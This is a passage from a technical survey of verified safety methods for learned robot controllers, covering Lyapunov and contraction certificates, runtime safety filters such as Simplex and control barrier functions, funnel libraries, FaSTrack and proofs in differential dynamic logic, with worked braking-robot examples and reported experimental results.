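None of these proofs includes a disturbance. For the braking robot, a disturbance of up to D adds at most D|2v − q| to V', because the derivative of V with respect to the speed v is 2v − q. With D = 0.1 m/s², V is certain to fall wherever √(q² + v²) exceeds 0.23, so the robot ends up near the resting point. With the full 0.5 m/s², the threshold rises to 1.12 and V is certain to fall only in the corners of the box, so the robot would need a different certificate, and perhaps a different controller.

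Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) train certificates with this worst-case term in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*. They limit how sharply V can bend, which gives their verifier tighter bounds. The verifier computes the value and slope at the middle of each box and allows for the largest possible curvature. Halving the box's width cuts the curvature error to a quarter, while an error based only on the steepest possible slope would halve.

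On a graphics processor, proving the decrease for certificates with one hidden layer took 13 seconds for a cart-pole, 8 minutes for a planar quadrotor and 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight state variables. With three hidden layers, the cart-pole took 78 seconds. For the pendulum, the verified region covered 72 to 75% of the chosen state space, compared with 23% for LQR.

All of these methods train the controller to suit a certificate. A policy from reinforcement learning may have no simple Lyapunov function. For example, a pendulum with a weak motor has to swing back and forth to build up energy, so it repeatedly moves away from the upright position. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, require only that a weighted average of V over the next M steps be lower than its current value. They build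 V by adding a learned correction to the policy's value function.

The condition held at all 10,000 states they sampled for the pendulum with M = 15, and at all one million for a cart-pole with M = 20. They did not prove it for the states in between. When they also trained the controller, they could prove the condition with alpha-beta-CROWN. Raising M from 1 to 3 enlarged the pendulum's region from 43 to 90, but a planar quadrotor's only from 103 to 114, and the proofs took longer. The robot may leave the level set for a few steps, but it is proven to stay inside the box.

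### One certificate for every plan

*Contraction* is a property of all pairs of motions in a region, whereas a region of attraction is defined for one resting point and a sum-of-squares funnel for one plan. Under contraction, if two robots run the same controller from different states in the region, the distance between their states shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct), for some positive rate c.

The braking robot with u = q − v has this property. The difference between two of its motions follows the same equations as q and v, so the V from the example also measures how far apart the motions are. The distance √V shrinks at a rate of at least 0.27 per second and halves in about 2.5 seconds.

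For a nonlinear robot, the way to measure distance may have to vary with the state. A *metric* M(x) assigns a small difference δ the squared length δᵀM(x)δ. Let J be the matrix that describes how the closed loop's rates of change depend on each state variable, and let M' be the rate at which M changes along the motion. The region is contracting if, at every state in it,

MJ + JᵀM + M' + 2cM is negative semidefinite

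which means that no difference δ gives a positive result.

To follow a plan with states x_plan(t) and commands u_plan(t), the robot uses

u = π(x) − π(x_plan) + u_plan

When the robot is on the plan, the first two terms cancel and it executes the planned command. The plan is therefore a motion of the closed loop, and every nearby motion converges to it. A robot that starts within a distance R of the plan stays in a tube of radius Re^(−ct) around it. The same certificate covers every plan that obeys the dynamics, as long as the tube stays inside the verified region. The commands must also enter the dynamics in a way that leaves the contraction condition unchanged. If each command directly drives its own state variable, this holds whenever the metric doesn't depend on those variables.

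This bound assumes no disturbance. If a disturbance can push the robot by up to w per second, measured with the metric, the tube's radius settles at w/c, as in the braking robot's funnel.

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (March 2026), Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov applied this to a quadrotor with ten state variables: position, velocity, thrust and three angles. They trained the controller and the metric together, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. CROWN bounded the contraction condition over whole boxes during training, so the proof was complete as soon as the penalty reached zero. The verified region grew in steps from 1% to 100% of its intended width. Training took 582 seconds on a desktop computer, plus about a minute to compile the program.

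CROWN gives an interval for each entry of a 10 × 10 matrix. The worst matrix for a given difference δ depends only on the signs of δ's ten entries, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 checks give the exact answer, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ for trying every combination of interval ends. Harapanahalli and colleagues also split the region into 100 pieces, so one pass takes about 100,000 checks. Graphics processors do this quickly, but each additional state variable doubles the number of checks.

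The verified region covers positions within 10 m of the centre, speeds up to 5 m/s in each direction, and roll and pitch up to 22.5°. The guarantee for a single plan can cover a much smaller region. The tube must stay inside the verified region in all ten variables, and the simplest bound also shrinks the allowed starting distance by a factor of √50, because the metric may weight some directions 50 times as heavily as others. Around a hovering plan, the bound guarantees convergence only if the drone starts within about 6 cm and 3° of the plan. An exact calculation of the tube could guarantee convergence from farther away, but it requires finding shortest paths under the metric.

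Harapanahalli and colleagues don't prove that the drone stays in the verified region, and in their simulations some runs left it before returning. They also don't limit the commands. In their model, the controller sets the turning rates directly, ignoring the time a real drone takes to change them.

### What verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a Lyapunov benchmark that shows the size of problem current tools are expected to solve. It uses a planar quadrotor with six state variables and a network with 275 parameters. As in Cersyve's proofs, a ReLU network replaces the robot's equations, so the verifier does not have to bound sines and cosines. The 80 tasks are to check whether the Lyapunov conditions hold in randomly chosen bands c₁ < V(x) < c₂, with an average time limit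 of 27 seconds. At least five of the thirteen tools, including CORA, did not attempt the benchmark, although CORA handled the 12-variable quadrotor in the set-propagation competition.

The same competition includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but its verification tasks cover only small changes to individual images. A Lyapunov proof must cover a whole region of states, so it can be hard even for a tiny network.

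Alpha-beta-CROWN won the competition overall. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so the scoring strongly favours sound tools. Rounding still makes some cases ambiguous. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification by a small tolerance, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly.

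These networks may be too small, and their regions too narrow, to matter for real robots. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's controllers have 177 parameters and their certificates about 340. The two networks for the ten-variable quadrotor together have roughly 6,000, and the unverified value function for a 13-variable quadrotor has almost 90 times as many.

Small networks can be enough when the input is a handful of positions and speeds, and the certificate can be simpler still, as the quadratic function showed on path tracking. Region size also depends heavily on training. For the cart-pole, Li and colleagues proved stability over a region 330 times as large as the best earlier one. The limit on the number of state variables is harder to overcome. Wei and colleagues show that the worst-case number of boxes in their method grows exponentially with the number of variables, so faster computers make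 room for only a few more. A much larger, unverified network can still do the robot's everyday work, as long as the robot stays where the small verified controller is certain to bring it safely to rest.

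## Overriding a learned controller at run time

A safety filter reads the robot's state and the learned controller's command, then either passes the command to the motors or replaces it. The safety proof only has to cover a safe set and a backup action that keeps the robot inside it. The learned controller can therefore be a network of any size, and engineers can retrain it without repeating the proof.

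The proof uses the same induction as before, one reading at a time. The filter passes the learned command only if, under every disturbance within the bound, the robot avoids the failure set until the next reading and is then still in the safe set. Otherwise the filter applies the backup action, which keeps the robot in the safe set.

The set can come from any of the earlier methods, but the filter's guarantee is no stronger than the set's. An unverified learned value function can still make a useful filter, as in the ConDR tests, but that filter has no guarantee.

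### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues devised the *Simplex architecture*, which combines an unverified *advanced controller*, a verified *baseline controller* and a decision module that switches between them. At each reading, the decision module does the following:

1. Take the state and the advanced controller's command.
2. Work out every state the robot could reach by the next reading under that command.
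3. If all of them are *recoverable*, send the command to the motors.
4. Otherwise, hand control to the baseline controller.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recoverable set as the states from which the baseline controller keeps the robot in that set forever without breaking any safety constraint. This set is usually smaller than the safe set because it depends on one controller. If the braking robot's baseline controller braked at 1.5 m/s², the robot would need 2 m instead of 1.33 m to stop from 2 m/s under the worst disturbance.

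The baseline controller can be very simple. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps fighter jets from flying into the ground, it is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). Step 2 can use forward reachability if the calculation finishes between readings. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes forward reachability as a concrete basis for the switching decision.

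Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the baseline controller in the original Simplex design never gives back control once it has taken over. Their version returns control to the network and also retrains it while the robot runs, so that it makes fewer unsafe proposals. The method in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) also returns control when the robot is safe and stable again.

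*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to verify the baseline controller in advance. The baseline controller proposes a sequence of backup commands, and the decision module checks that the advanced command followed by this sequence is safe and ends in a state where the robot can stay safe. If the check fails, the robot carries out the sequence that passed the previous check. Both controllers can therefore be neural networks. In one case study, the architecture provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

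### Acting one period early

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) uses the learned command while a value function V is positive and the best safe action otherwise. This rule is called the *least-restrictive filter* because it leaves every command unchanged until the robot reaches the boundary of the safe set.

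The rule assumes that the filter watches the robot continuously. For the braking robot at 2 m/s, V reaches zero 1.33 m from the wall. But with readings every 0.1 s, the learned controller may accelerate at 2 m/s² for a full period before the filter can respond, while the disturbance adds another 0.5 m/s². In that period

- the speed rises to 2 + 2.5 × 0.1 = 2.25 m/s
- the robot travels 2 × 0.1 + ½ × 2.5 × 0.1² = 0.21 m
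- the distance it then needs to stop grows to 2.25²/3 = 1.69 m

The filter must therefore act at 1.90 m. If it acted only when V reached zero, it could let the robot accelerate from 1.34 m, and the robot would then hit the wall at 1.3 m/s despite full braking.

A filter that checks the proposed command can wait longer before overriding it. If the learned controller is already braking at 1 m/s², the same calculation gives 1.47 m. Simplex designs often use a cruder rule that shrinks the recoverable set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the length of a time step. At speeds up to 3 m/s, the braking robot's V can fall by at most 8 m per second, or 0.8 m per period. Using 0.8 m as the margin at all these speeds would make the filter act at 2.13 m when the robot is moving at 2 m/s.

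Computation and communication also take time. The racing car that Feng, Sahin and colleagues tested had a delay of about 50 ms. With the same delay, the braking robot could accelerate for 0.15 s before the backup took effect, so the filter would have to act at 2.21 m.

### Changing the command as little as possible

The braking robot doesn't need to brake fully if the disturbance is mild, and sudden switches between controllers are hard on motors and passengers. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues describe two smoother filters in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023).

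The *smooth least-restrictive filter* also intervenes only at the boundary. There it picks the command closest to the learned one among those that keep V from falling. Fisac and colleagues considered this option but preferred the best safe action because it raises V the most, which gives more protection if the model is wrong.

The *smooth blending filter* starts earlier. At every state, it makes the smallest change to the learned command that satisfies

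min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d) ≥ −γV

where γ is a positive constant. V may fall quickly when it is large, but only slowly near the boundary, and at V = 0 it may not fall at all. Other filters use the same condition with functions that do not come from a Hamilton-Jacobi equation. Engineers call such a function a *control barrier function*. If the command enters the dynamics linearly, the condition is linear in u, so a small quadratic program finds the closest command.

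For the braking robot, the condition works out as

u ≤ −2 + 3γV/(2v)

At 2 m/s with γ = 1 per second, the filter starts to limit the command 6.7 m from the wall. At 4 m it stops the robot from speeding up, at 2.7 m it requires braking of at least 1 m/s², and at 1.33 m it requires full braking. With γ = 5 per second, it doesn't limit the command until 2.4 m. A larger γ restricts the learned controller less but makes the braking more sudden. If the filter runs every 0.1 s, it has to check V at the next reading instead of its current rate of change. For γ = 1 per second, V at the next reading must be at least 90% of its present value.

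### Planning to end in the safe set

A blending filter looks only at the present command, so it may let a robot take a route that soon leaves it no good options. Wang and colleagues instead put the safe set into the planning problem:

1. Find a short sequence of commands that minimises the task cost, respects the control limits and avoids the failure set at every step.
2. Require V at the end of the sequence to be at least a small positive number.
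3. Carry out the first command, read the state and plan again.

If V is exact and the model has no disturbance, a robot that starts in the safe set always has a valid plan, however short the planning horizon. After the robot executes the first command, the rest of the plan still ends in the safe set, and some further command keeps the robot there. Appending that command to the rest of the plan gives a new valid plan.

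This method replaces the controller, but it can filter a learned controller's commands instead if it minimises the distance between its own commands and the learned ones. It is then called a *model predictive safety filter*. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses such a filter on a small drone. To allow for disturbances, the filter plans with sets of possible states and requires the last set to lie inside a region where a known controller can keep the drone.

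Wang and colleagues tested their method on a seven-joint robot arm carrying a heavy weight past an obstacle. The arm has 14 state variables, so they had to learn V with a network. The blending filter corrects the plain predictive controller. Each planning step in simulation is 0.04 s. The table gives the share of trials without a collision.

| Test | Plain predictive control | Blending filter | Value-constrained control |
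|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 6 steps ahead (100 trials) | 53% | 80% | 80% |
| Simulation, 10 steps ahead (100 trials) | 81% | 88% | 84% |
| Simulation, 15 steps ahead (100 trials) | 84% | 82% | 88% |
| Real arm (10 trials) | 30% | 40% | 80% |

In simulation, the value function helped most when the planner had a short horizon, and results were similar whether a filter or the planner used it. The two methods differed more on the real arm, but with ten trials each, the difference could be due to chance.

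The guarantee rules out these collisions only if V is exact and the solver always finds a valid plan. Value-constrained control failed 83 times in simulation across all horizons. In 72 of those failures, the solver had already returned a plan that broke the condition on V while the arm was still inside the learned safe set. Requiring a larger V at the end of the plan is the obvious precaution, but it can make the problem harder to solve and the solver unstable.

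### A drone that learned to fly from free fall

Fisac and colleagues gave an early demonstration that a filter can be used with a very bad controller. Their quadrotor started in mid-air with all of its controller's weights set to zero, and had to learn to follow a changing target height between a floor and a ceiling 2.8 m apart. The filter used a model with only two state variables, height and vertical speed, and allowed for disturbances of up to 1.5 m/s². It looked up V and the safe action in a table computed before the flight.

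The drone immediately went into free fall. At the edge of the safe set, the filter commanded full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. The drone never crashed, and the filter kept intervening until, after about 40 seconds, the learned controller climbed towards its target. By 60 seconds the drone was roughly following the target, and the filter intervened only during fast descents.

In another flight, a fan on the floor created a disturbance that the model did not cover. With the filter alone, the drone hit the ground repeatedly. Fisac and colleagues then made the safe action also take over whenever measurements cast too much doubt on the assumed disturbance bound. With this change, the drone stayed out of the airflow.

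### Filters on legged robots

A humanoid has far too many state variables for a table. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained one network to predict the worst future harm after a given command, and a second to correct commands whose predicted harm is too high. One pass through the correcting network replaces a search over possible commands. In two smaller test systems, searching 1,025 random commands took 18 times as long.

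The filter was tested on a simulated 29-joint humanoid, which had to keep every part of its body out of a region representing a person. Each result comes from 4,096 runs.

| Task | Entered the region, no filter | Entered the region, filtered | Task score, no filter | Task score, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 19.6% | 0.05% | 2,428 | 2,365 |
| Walking after a push | 78.5% | 14.6% | 123 | 80 |

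The walking result corresponds to about two failures. A much simpler barrier filter, which treats the humanoid as a point that can change its velocity instantly, was equally safe at its two most cautious settings but scored only 2,094 and 2,182. After a push, the simpler filter's lowest failure rate was 15.5%, so the learned filter's advantage there is small. Zhang and colleagues state that their filter has no formal guarantee, and they demonstrated it on a real humanoid without reporting failure rates.

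*Shield-Loco* (Shirwatkar, Sanokowski and colleagues, 2026) is a filter that changes the footholds given to a four-legged robot's learned walking controller on cluttered ground. It simulates the next five footsteps with a full physics model. If it predicts a collision, it tries 512 variations at a time to find safer footholds. In simulation, it worked better than two filters that model the robot as a simple wheeled vehicle, but the robot still touched obstacles for about 30 time steps per run.

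More computation made the result worse. Doubling the search from three rounds to six raised the planning time from 0.26 to 0.64 s and the number of time steps in contact from 29 to 46. The robot keeps walking under the learned controller while the filter plans, so a longer search produces a plan for a state that the robot has already left.

In two hardware tests, safety filters failed when the disturbance differed from the one they assumed. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a four-legged robot crossed a slippery, sideways-sloping ramp. It consistently slid out of its safe region, both without a filter and with one that assumed no disturbance. A filter based on 5,000 steps of measured disturbances succeeded in four out of five runs. In *LEAP-CBF* (2026), a Hamilton-Jacobi filter was meant to keep a four-legged robot away from a small drone. The filter's model assumed that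 the drone would hold its heading, and the two robots collided when the drone turned into the four-legged robot's path.

### Chattering at the boundary

A least-restrictive filter can switch back and forth many times a second. Suppose the braking robot's learned controller always accelerates and there is no disturbance. At 2 m/s and 1.90 m from the wall, the filter brakes for one period. This slows the robot to 1.8 m/s at 1.71 m from the wall, which is far enough for the learned controller to regain control. The robot accelerates back to 2 m/s in 0.1 s, and the filter has to brake again. The command goes from −2 to +2 and back to −2 m/s² in three periods.

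Fisac and colleagues saw chattering for several seconds after their drone's first fall. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measure chattering by how fast the commands change over a run, which reveals the problem even when the robot's path looks smooth.

One way to reduce switching is to return control to the learned controller only when the robot is well inside the safe set. For the braking robot, the filter could wait until there are 30 cm to spare. A blending filter avoids most of the switching because its limit on the command changes gradually. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) uses blending for a robot hand, gradually steering the learned command as the hand approaches the boundary of the safe set.

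### Starting outside the safe set

The induction assumes that the robot starts inside the safe set, but a hard push or late activation of the filter can leave it outside. A blending filter's quadratic program may then have no solution. When V is negative, for example, the braking robot would have to brake harder than its limit of 2 m/s² to satisfy the condition. Software that does not handle this case may stop or send an old command.

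The safest available action is still worth taking when the robot is outside the safe set. At 1.1 m from the wall and 2 m/s, the braking robot is outside the set, but full braking stops it 10 cm short of the wall if there is no disturbance. Under the worst disturbance it hits the wall at 0.8 m/s, still much slower than without braking. The filter from Zhang and colleagues handles this case without a separate rule, because its training penalises predicted harm even when no command can avoid it. In pushes where every tested method failed, the humanoid entered the protected region by an average of 15 cm with the filter and 25 cm without one.

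### Lost performance and training under the filter

A filter that considers only safety can prevent the robot from doing its job. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) tested a four-legged robot that had to jump a gap, with 1,000 simulated runs per filter. A filter that only avoided failure rarely let the robot complete the jump, presumably because staying put is safer than jumping. A filter that also aimed for the far side often got the robot across, but did not require it to stay safe after landing. The robot succeeded much more often when the filter required it to cross safely, land safely and stay safe afterwards.

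Even a well-designed filter changes how the robot responds to commands, so a controller trained without the filter is not suited to running with it. In one of the smaller tests by Zhang and colleagues, a simulated car scored 19.2 when its controller had trained with the filter active and 9.0 when it had not. Training without the filter also reduced safety from 100% to 98.4%, possibly because that controller proposed more unsafe commands, which made a good filter harder to learn.

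Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues describe three changes to training, which engineers can combine:

- Filter every command during training. The learning algorithm should usually record the command it proposed together with the result of the filtered one, so that it treats the filter as part of the robot.
- Subtract a penalty proportional to |u_proposed − u_applied|² from the reward.
- Start each training run from a state where the filter can find a safe plan.

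A valid filter also prevents violations during training if the learner's commands pass through it and each run starts from a safe state, so the learner can practise on real hardware. On a real drone, a controller trained with the filter followed its path more smoothly than one trained without it.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with an ideal filter leads to the same final performance as optimising directly under hard safety constraints. An ideal filter blocks every unsafe command and changes no safe one. A blending filter is not ideal in this sense because it also changes safe commands at some distance from the boundary.

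The theorem covers the controller and filter together. If unsafe commands never have any effect, the learner gets no feedback that discourages them. The braking robot's controller could learn to drive at the wall at full speed and rely on the filter to do all the braking. The robot would look safe until someone removed the filter or used a wrong model in it. Counting the filter's interventions during ordinary driving, or running the learned controller without the filter in simulation, reveals this dependence. The penalty on corrections discourages the dependence, but a heavy penalty also changes the task the controller is learning.

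### Harms missing from the failure set

A filter prevents only the failures that someone has defined. Zhang and colleagues did not count falling as unsafe, so after a hard push their humanoid gives up its balance and falls away from the protected region. This is the intended behaviour if the region contains a person, but it would be a failure if someone were standing where the robot falls. The results reflect these falls only in the low task score after a push.

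The filter can also be unable to control the part of the robot that causes the harm. Shirwatkar and colleagues found that most of the remaining contacts came from legs in mid-swing or from extra steps the learned controller took, not from bad footholds. Their simulations penalise any collision, but the filter can change only the footholds. They suggest retraining the walking controller on data the filter collects.

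Such problems appear in tests that record every kind of damage, not only violations of the stated constraint. Adding a newly discovered harm to the failure set requires computing a new safe set, often with more state variables. For the braking robot, accounting for a cart close behind it would raise the state dimension from two to four.

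## Restricting a learned planner to verified motions

A safety filter corrects a bad command after the learned controller has proposed it. No correction is needed if the learned component can only choose options known to be safe. For example, a network could choose which of 40 proven manoeuvres an aircraft flies next, or use a simplified model of a robot to plan a path that the real robot is guaranteed to follow closely. A bad choice then wastes time but doesn't cause a collision. Engineers can also prove before deployment that a network's own commands always stay within a permitted range.

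### Choosing from a library of funnels

A funnel for a drone takes minutes or hours to compute, so the drone can't compute a new one each time it sees a tree. Majumdar and Tedrake compute a library of funnels in advance. During the flight, the planner does the following:

1. Take a funnel whose inlet (its region at the start) fits the outlet of the previous funnel.
2. Shift it so that the robot's current state lies in the inlet.
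3. Check whether the region it sweeps out touches any obstacle that the sensors report.
4. If it does, try another shift or another funnel. If none is free, carry out a failsafe manoeuvre, such as stopping or hovering.

Funnels can be shifted in space because the equations of motion don't depend on the robot's position. Only the other variables, such as speed and tilt, need to fit, with their range at one funnel's outlet lying within the next funnel's inlet. In the braking robot's funnel, the speed error narrows from 0.5 to 0.28 m/s within a second, so the robot can enter another funnel of the same kind that starts at the same planned speed. The position error grows during that second, but it doesn't accumulate across funnels because the next one starts from the robot's measured position.

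A learned policy can use a camera image or a map to rank the funnels. Steps 2 and 3 then check its first choice, or its second if the first fails, so nobody has to prove anything about the network.

The check must also cover what happens after the funnel ends. A funnel that ends just in front of a tree is collision-free, but it may leave the robot without a safe next move. Majumdar and Tedrake assume that a failsafe is available whenever the robot replans. Their simulated ground vehicle had no failsafe, because it always drove at 9 to 11 m/s. They compared the funnel planner with one that chose the path with the most clearance, running each in 100 random obstacle fields until the vehicle hit something. The funnel planner usually got further, but it presumably still crashed when no funnel fitted.

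For a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, they removed this problem by requiring the forest's obstacles to be small enough, and the gaps between them wide enough, that one of the library's 21 funnels is always free of obstacles. The quadrotor can then keep flying forever. Each funnel took 20 to 25 minutes to compute.

### Flight tests with a small aeroplane

Majumdar and Tedrake also tested the method on a real aeroplane with a mass of 77 g and a wingspan of 44 cm. A launcher sent it across a room at 4 to 5 m/s while motion-capture cameras tracked it. The planner received the obstacles' positions only after the launch.

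The first experiment tested whether an aeroplane would stay inside a computed funnel. Computing the funnel took about an hour for a model with 12 state variables. The computation did not prove that the aeroplane would stay inside, because it relied on a Taylor polynomial and ten sample times and ignored wind, model errors and control limits. The aeroplane still stayed inside on all 30 flights. This result is consistent with the aeroplane leaving the funnel on up to 9.5% of flights, at 95% confidence.

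They then built a library of 40 manoeuvres and set up 15 obstacle courses with poles and, in one case, a hoop that left 23 cm of clearance on either side of the aeroplane. About 35% of the gaps between neighbouring obstacles were narrower than the wingspan. The aeroplane got through 14 of the 15 courses. Small shifts of the funnels mattered a great deal, because the library was unlikely to contain one that passed exactly through the middle of the hoop.

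On the remaining course, the aeroplane clipped a pole near the end of an aggressive manoeuvre because its controls had reached their limits. Majumdar and Tedrake had left these limits out of the funnel computation to save computing time, so the certificate was wrong for that manoeuvre. A learned policy could have chosen the same manoeuvre, and the collision check would have accepted it.

The room was too small for more than one funnel per flight, so these tests did not cover chaining funnels. The researchers repeated a few launches that went wrong and triggered the failsafe, and they left the failed attempts out of the success count.

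### Replanning and learned choices

A planner may have to revise a long chain of funnels when an obstacle moves or a new one comes into view. *PiP-X* (Jaffar and Otte, 2022) stores the funnels in a graph. Some links represent travel through a funnel, and others connect one funnel's outlet to another's inlet when the outlet fits inside it. When the sensors detect a change, the planner removes the blocked funnels and repairs only the affected part of the route. Jaffar and Otte tested this on a simulated quadrotor in a maze and in randomly generated forests. A funnel bounds only the robot's motion, so guaranteeing that the robot won't collide with a moving obstacle also requires a bound on where that obstacle can go.

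The collision check does not measure how often a learned planner will find a collision-free path. Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer (2021), in *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries*, train the planner by optimising a bound on how often it will fail in new environments. They count a choice of funnel as a success only if the entire funnel meets the specification. The resulting guarantee is statistical across environments, which must resemble those used in training, but it holds for every disturbance within the assumed limits. They demonstrated the method in simulation on a car on a five-lane highway and a drone flying between obstacles in wind.

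### Following a simple planner at a bounded distance

In FaSTrack, short for Fast and Safe Tracking, the planner uses a very simple model instead of a fixed list of motions. The model might be a point that can move in any direction up to a top speed, and the real robot follows this point. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) calculates the largest possible distance between the robot and the point by solving a Hamilton-Jacobi game, in which the robot's commands keep the distance small against the worst-case motion of the point and the worst-case wind. The planner then enlarges every obstacle by this distance, so the robot avoids the real obstacles as long as the point avoids the enlarged ones. The game uses only the robot's position relative to the point, so one calculation is valid for every map.

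Suppose the braking robot follows a point that can move at up to W in either direction and can reverse instantly. In the worst case, the point drives towards the wall until the robot has matched its speed, and then reverses. Their speeds now differ by 2W. Under the worst disturbance, the robot can change its speed by only 1.5 m/s every second, so it moves (2W)²/(2 × 1.5) = 4W²/3 relative to the point before their speeds match again. If the robot was trailing the point by half that distance, it ends up ahead of it by the other half. The smallest error bound it can guarantee is therefore

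E = 2W²/3

The planner has to treat the wall as if it were 0.67 m closer when W = 1 m/s and 6 m closer when W = 3 m/s. The robot can stop from 3 m/s in 3 m, and the other 3 m guards against sudden reversals that a sensible planner would never make.

A longer paper of the same name, *FaSTrack* (Chen, Herbert and colleagues, 2021), applies the method to a quadrotor with ten state variables that follows a point with three. The point moves at up to 0.5 m/s along each axis, and the wind adds up to 0.1 m/s. The game splits as the near-hover quadrotor model did earlier, so a grid solver can handle it. The calculation took about 12 hours on a laptop and bounded the tracking error at about 0.9 m. The planned point can therefore only pass through gaps wider than 1.8 m plus the width of the drone. In a simulation with worst-case wind, the error stayed below the bound, and planning took about 5 ms per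 step.

The 2017 paper gives 0.81 m for the same drone with a tilt limit of 10° instead of 20°. A drone that can tilt further should follow more closely, so the two figures seem inconsistent. The bound also comes from a grid solver, so it is not proven to be sound.

The drone must also detect obstacles early enough. The planned point can be one error bound ahead of the drone and must stay at least another error bound away from any obstacle. Herbert and colleagues therefore require a sensor range of at least the longest step the planner can take plus twice the error bound.

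Herbert and colleagues list neural networks among the planners that FaSTrack can use. The network's path still has to pass a check against the enlarged obstacles and the speed limit. If the path fails, the planned point can stop, because its model allows stopping at any moment. The drone then stays within the bound around that point. This fallback isn't available with a planner model that always moves forward.

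A planned point that can change its speed only gradually cannot reverse instantly, but the tracking error may then grow without limit over time. In another example, Chen and colleagues had a quadrotor follow such a point. They calculated a bound on the error that grew over the first 15 seconds, and the calculation took 30 hours and 17 GB of memory. The bound was never below 1.11 m, while the error in simulation stayed below 0.45 m.

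### Plans that always end in a stop

Kousik, Vaskov and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging the gap between safety and real-time performance in receding-horizon trajectory design*, argue that funnel libraries offer too few motions and that FaSTrack has to guard against too many. Their method, reachability-based trajectory design, uses a continuous family of plans, each described by a few parameters. Before deployment, it computes a set that contains every motion the robot could make under any of these plans, including tracking error. While the robot drives, each obstacle rules out some parameter values, and an optimiser chooses among the rest.

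For the braking robot, the family could consist of plans that hold a speed of 2 m/s for τ seconds and then brake at 1 m/s². The planned distance is 2τ + 2 metres. With the tracking controller from the funnel example and an initial speed error of at most 0.25 m/s, the position error grows by at most 0.25 m per second and reaches 0.25(τ + 2). The robot may still be moving at 0.25 m/s when the plan ends, and needs another 2 cm to stop. If the wall is 5 m away, the plan is safe when

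2.25τ + 2.52 < 5

so every τ up to 1.1 s is allowed. A library with τ = 0, 0.5 and 1 s would contain three of these plans. A learned policy can choose any τ in the allowed range.

Each plan includes a failsafe stop. The robot carries out the first part of a plan while it computes the next one, and if it doesn't find a safe new plan in time, it follows the old one to a stop. This works only if the robot can see far enough ahead, and the guarantee applies only to obstacles that don't move. Kousik and colleagues tested the method in thousands of simulations and on two real robots that avoided randomly placed boxes. A two-wheeled Segway drove at up to 1.25 m/s and replanned every 0.5 s, and a small car-like robot drove at 1.5 m/s and replanned every 0.375 s.

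Later work keeps the stopping manoeuvre. In *Reachability-based Trajectory Design with Neural Implicit Safety Constraints* (2023), every plan must end at zero velocity by definition. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis* (2022) takes a sequence of actions proposed by a learning agent and adjusts it until it ends in a failsafe manoeuvre and its reachable set is free of collisions. If this fails, the robot carries out the failsafe from the previous plan. This works even with an untrained policy, so the agent can learn under the same protection. The reachable sets come from data rather than a known formula for the dynamics, so the guarantee also depends on the data.

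### Proving that a network stays inside an envelope

All of these designs still check every choice while the robot is moving. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, move the whole check to the time before deployment. *Differential dynamic logic* is a logic for programs that mix decisions with continuous motion. In it, the braking robot's safety claim for unlimited time looks like this:

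start → [(choose a permitted command; move for at most 0.1 s)\*] p > 0

The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that p > 0 holds after every possible run. The rule for permitted commands, called the *control envelope*, usually allows many commands in each state, so one proof covers every controller that satisfies it.

For the braking robot, an engineer could choose to keep p above v²/2 whenever the robot is approaching. Two kinds of command are then permitted:

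- braking at 1.5 m/s² or more, which leaves at least 1 m/s² under the worst disturbance
- any other command after which p is still above v²/2 at the next reading, whatever the disturbance does

An induction over the readings proves that the robot never hits the wall. KeYmaera X can check such proofs. It remains only to check that the network gives a permitted command in every state with p > v²/2. This check needs no set propagation and covers unlimited time, whereas the forward check needed 50 rounds of propagation to cover 5 seconds.

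The envelope must permit the network a range of commands. If it were the largest possible safe set, p > v²/3, the only permitted command near the boundary would be full braking at exactly 2 m/s², which a trained network is unlikely to produce unless something clips its output.

Most network verifiers accept only linear conditions, but the condition here contains v². Teuber and colleagues enclose such terms between piecewise linear bounds, run a standard verifier, and then test each counterexample against the exact condition. Around any counterexample, a ReLU network is a linear function, so the exact test has one variable per network input, regardless of the number of neurons.

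The running example is adaptive cruise control, in which a car must not hit a car ahead that drives at constant speed. Depending on the network and the approximation, the tool took 47 to 300 seconds to prove a network safe or to find all its unsafe regions.

They also checked eight networks that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft in level flight. Each has 270 neurons and is used after one particular earlier advisory. They proved the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe within about 20 minutes each, not counting "clear of conflict" advisories. The other six were unsafe, and listing all their unsafe regions took 4 to 5 hours each. In one case, a network advised a climb and then a descent, which led to a near collision 6 seconds later.

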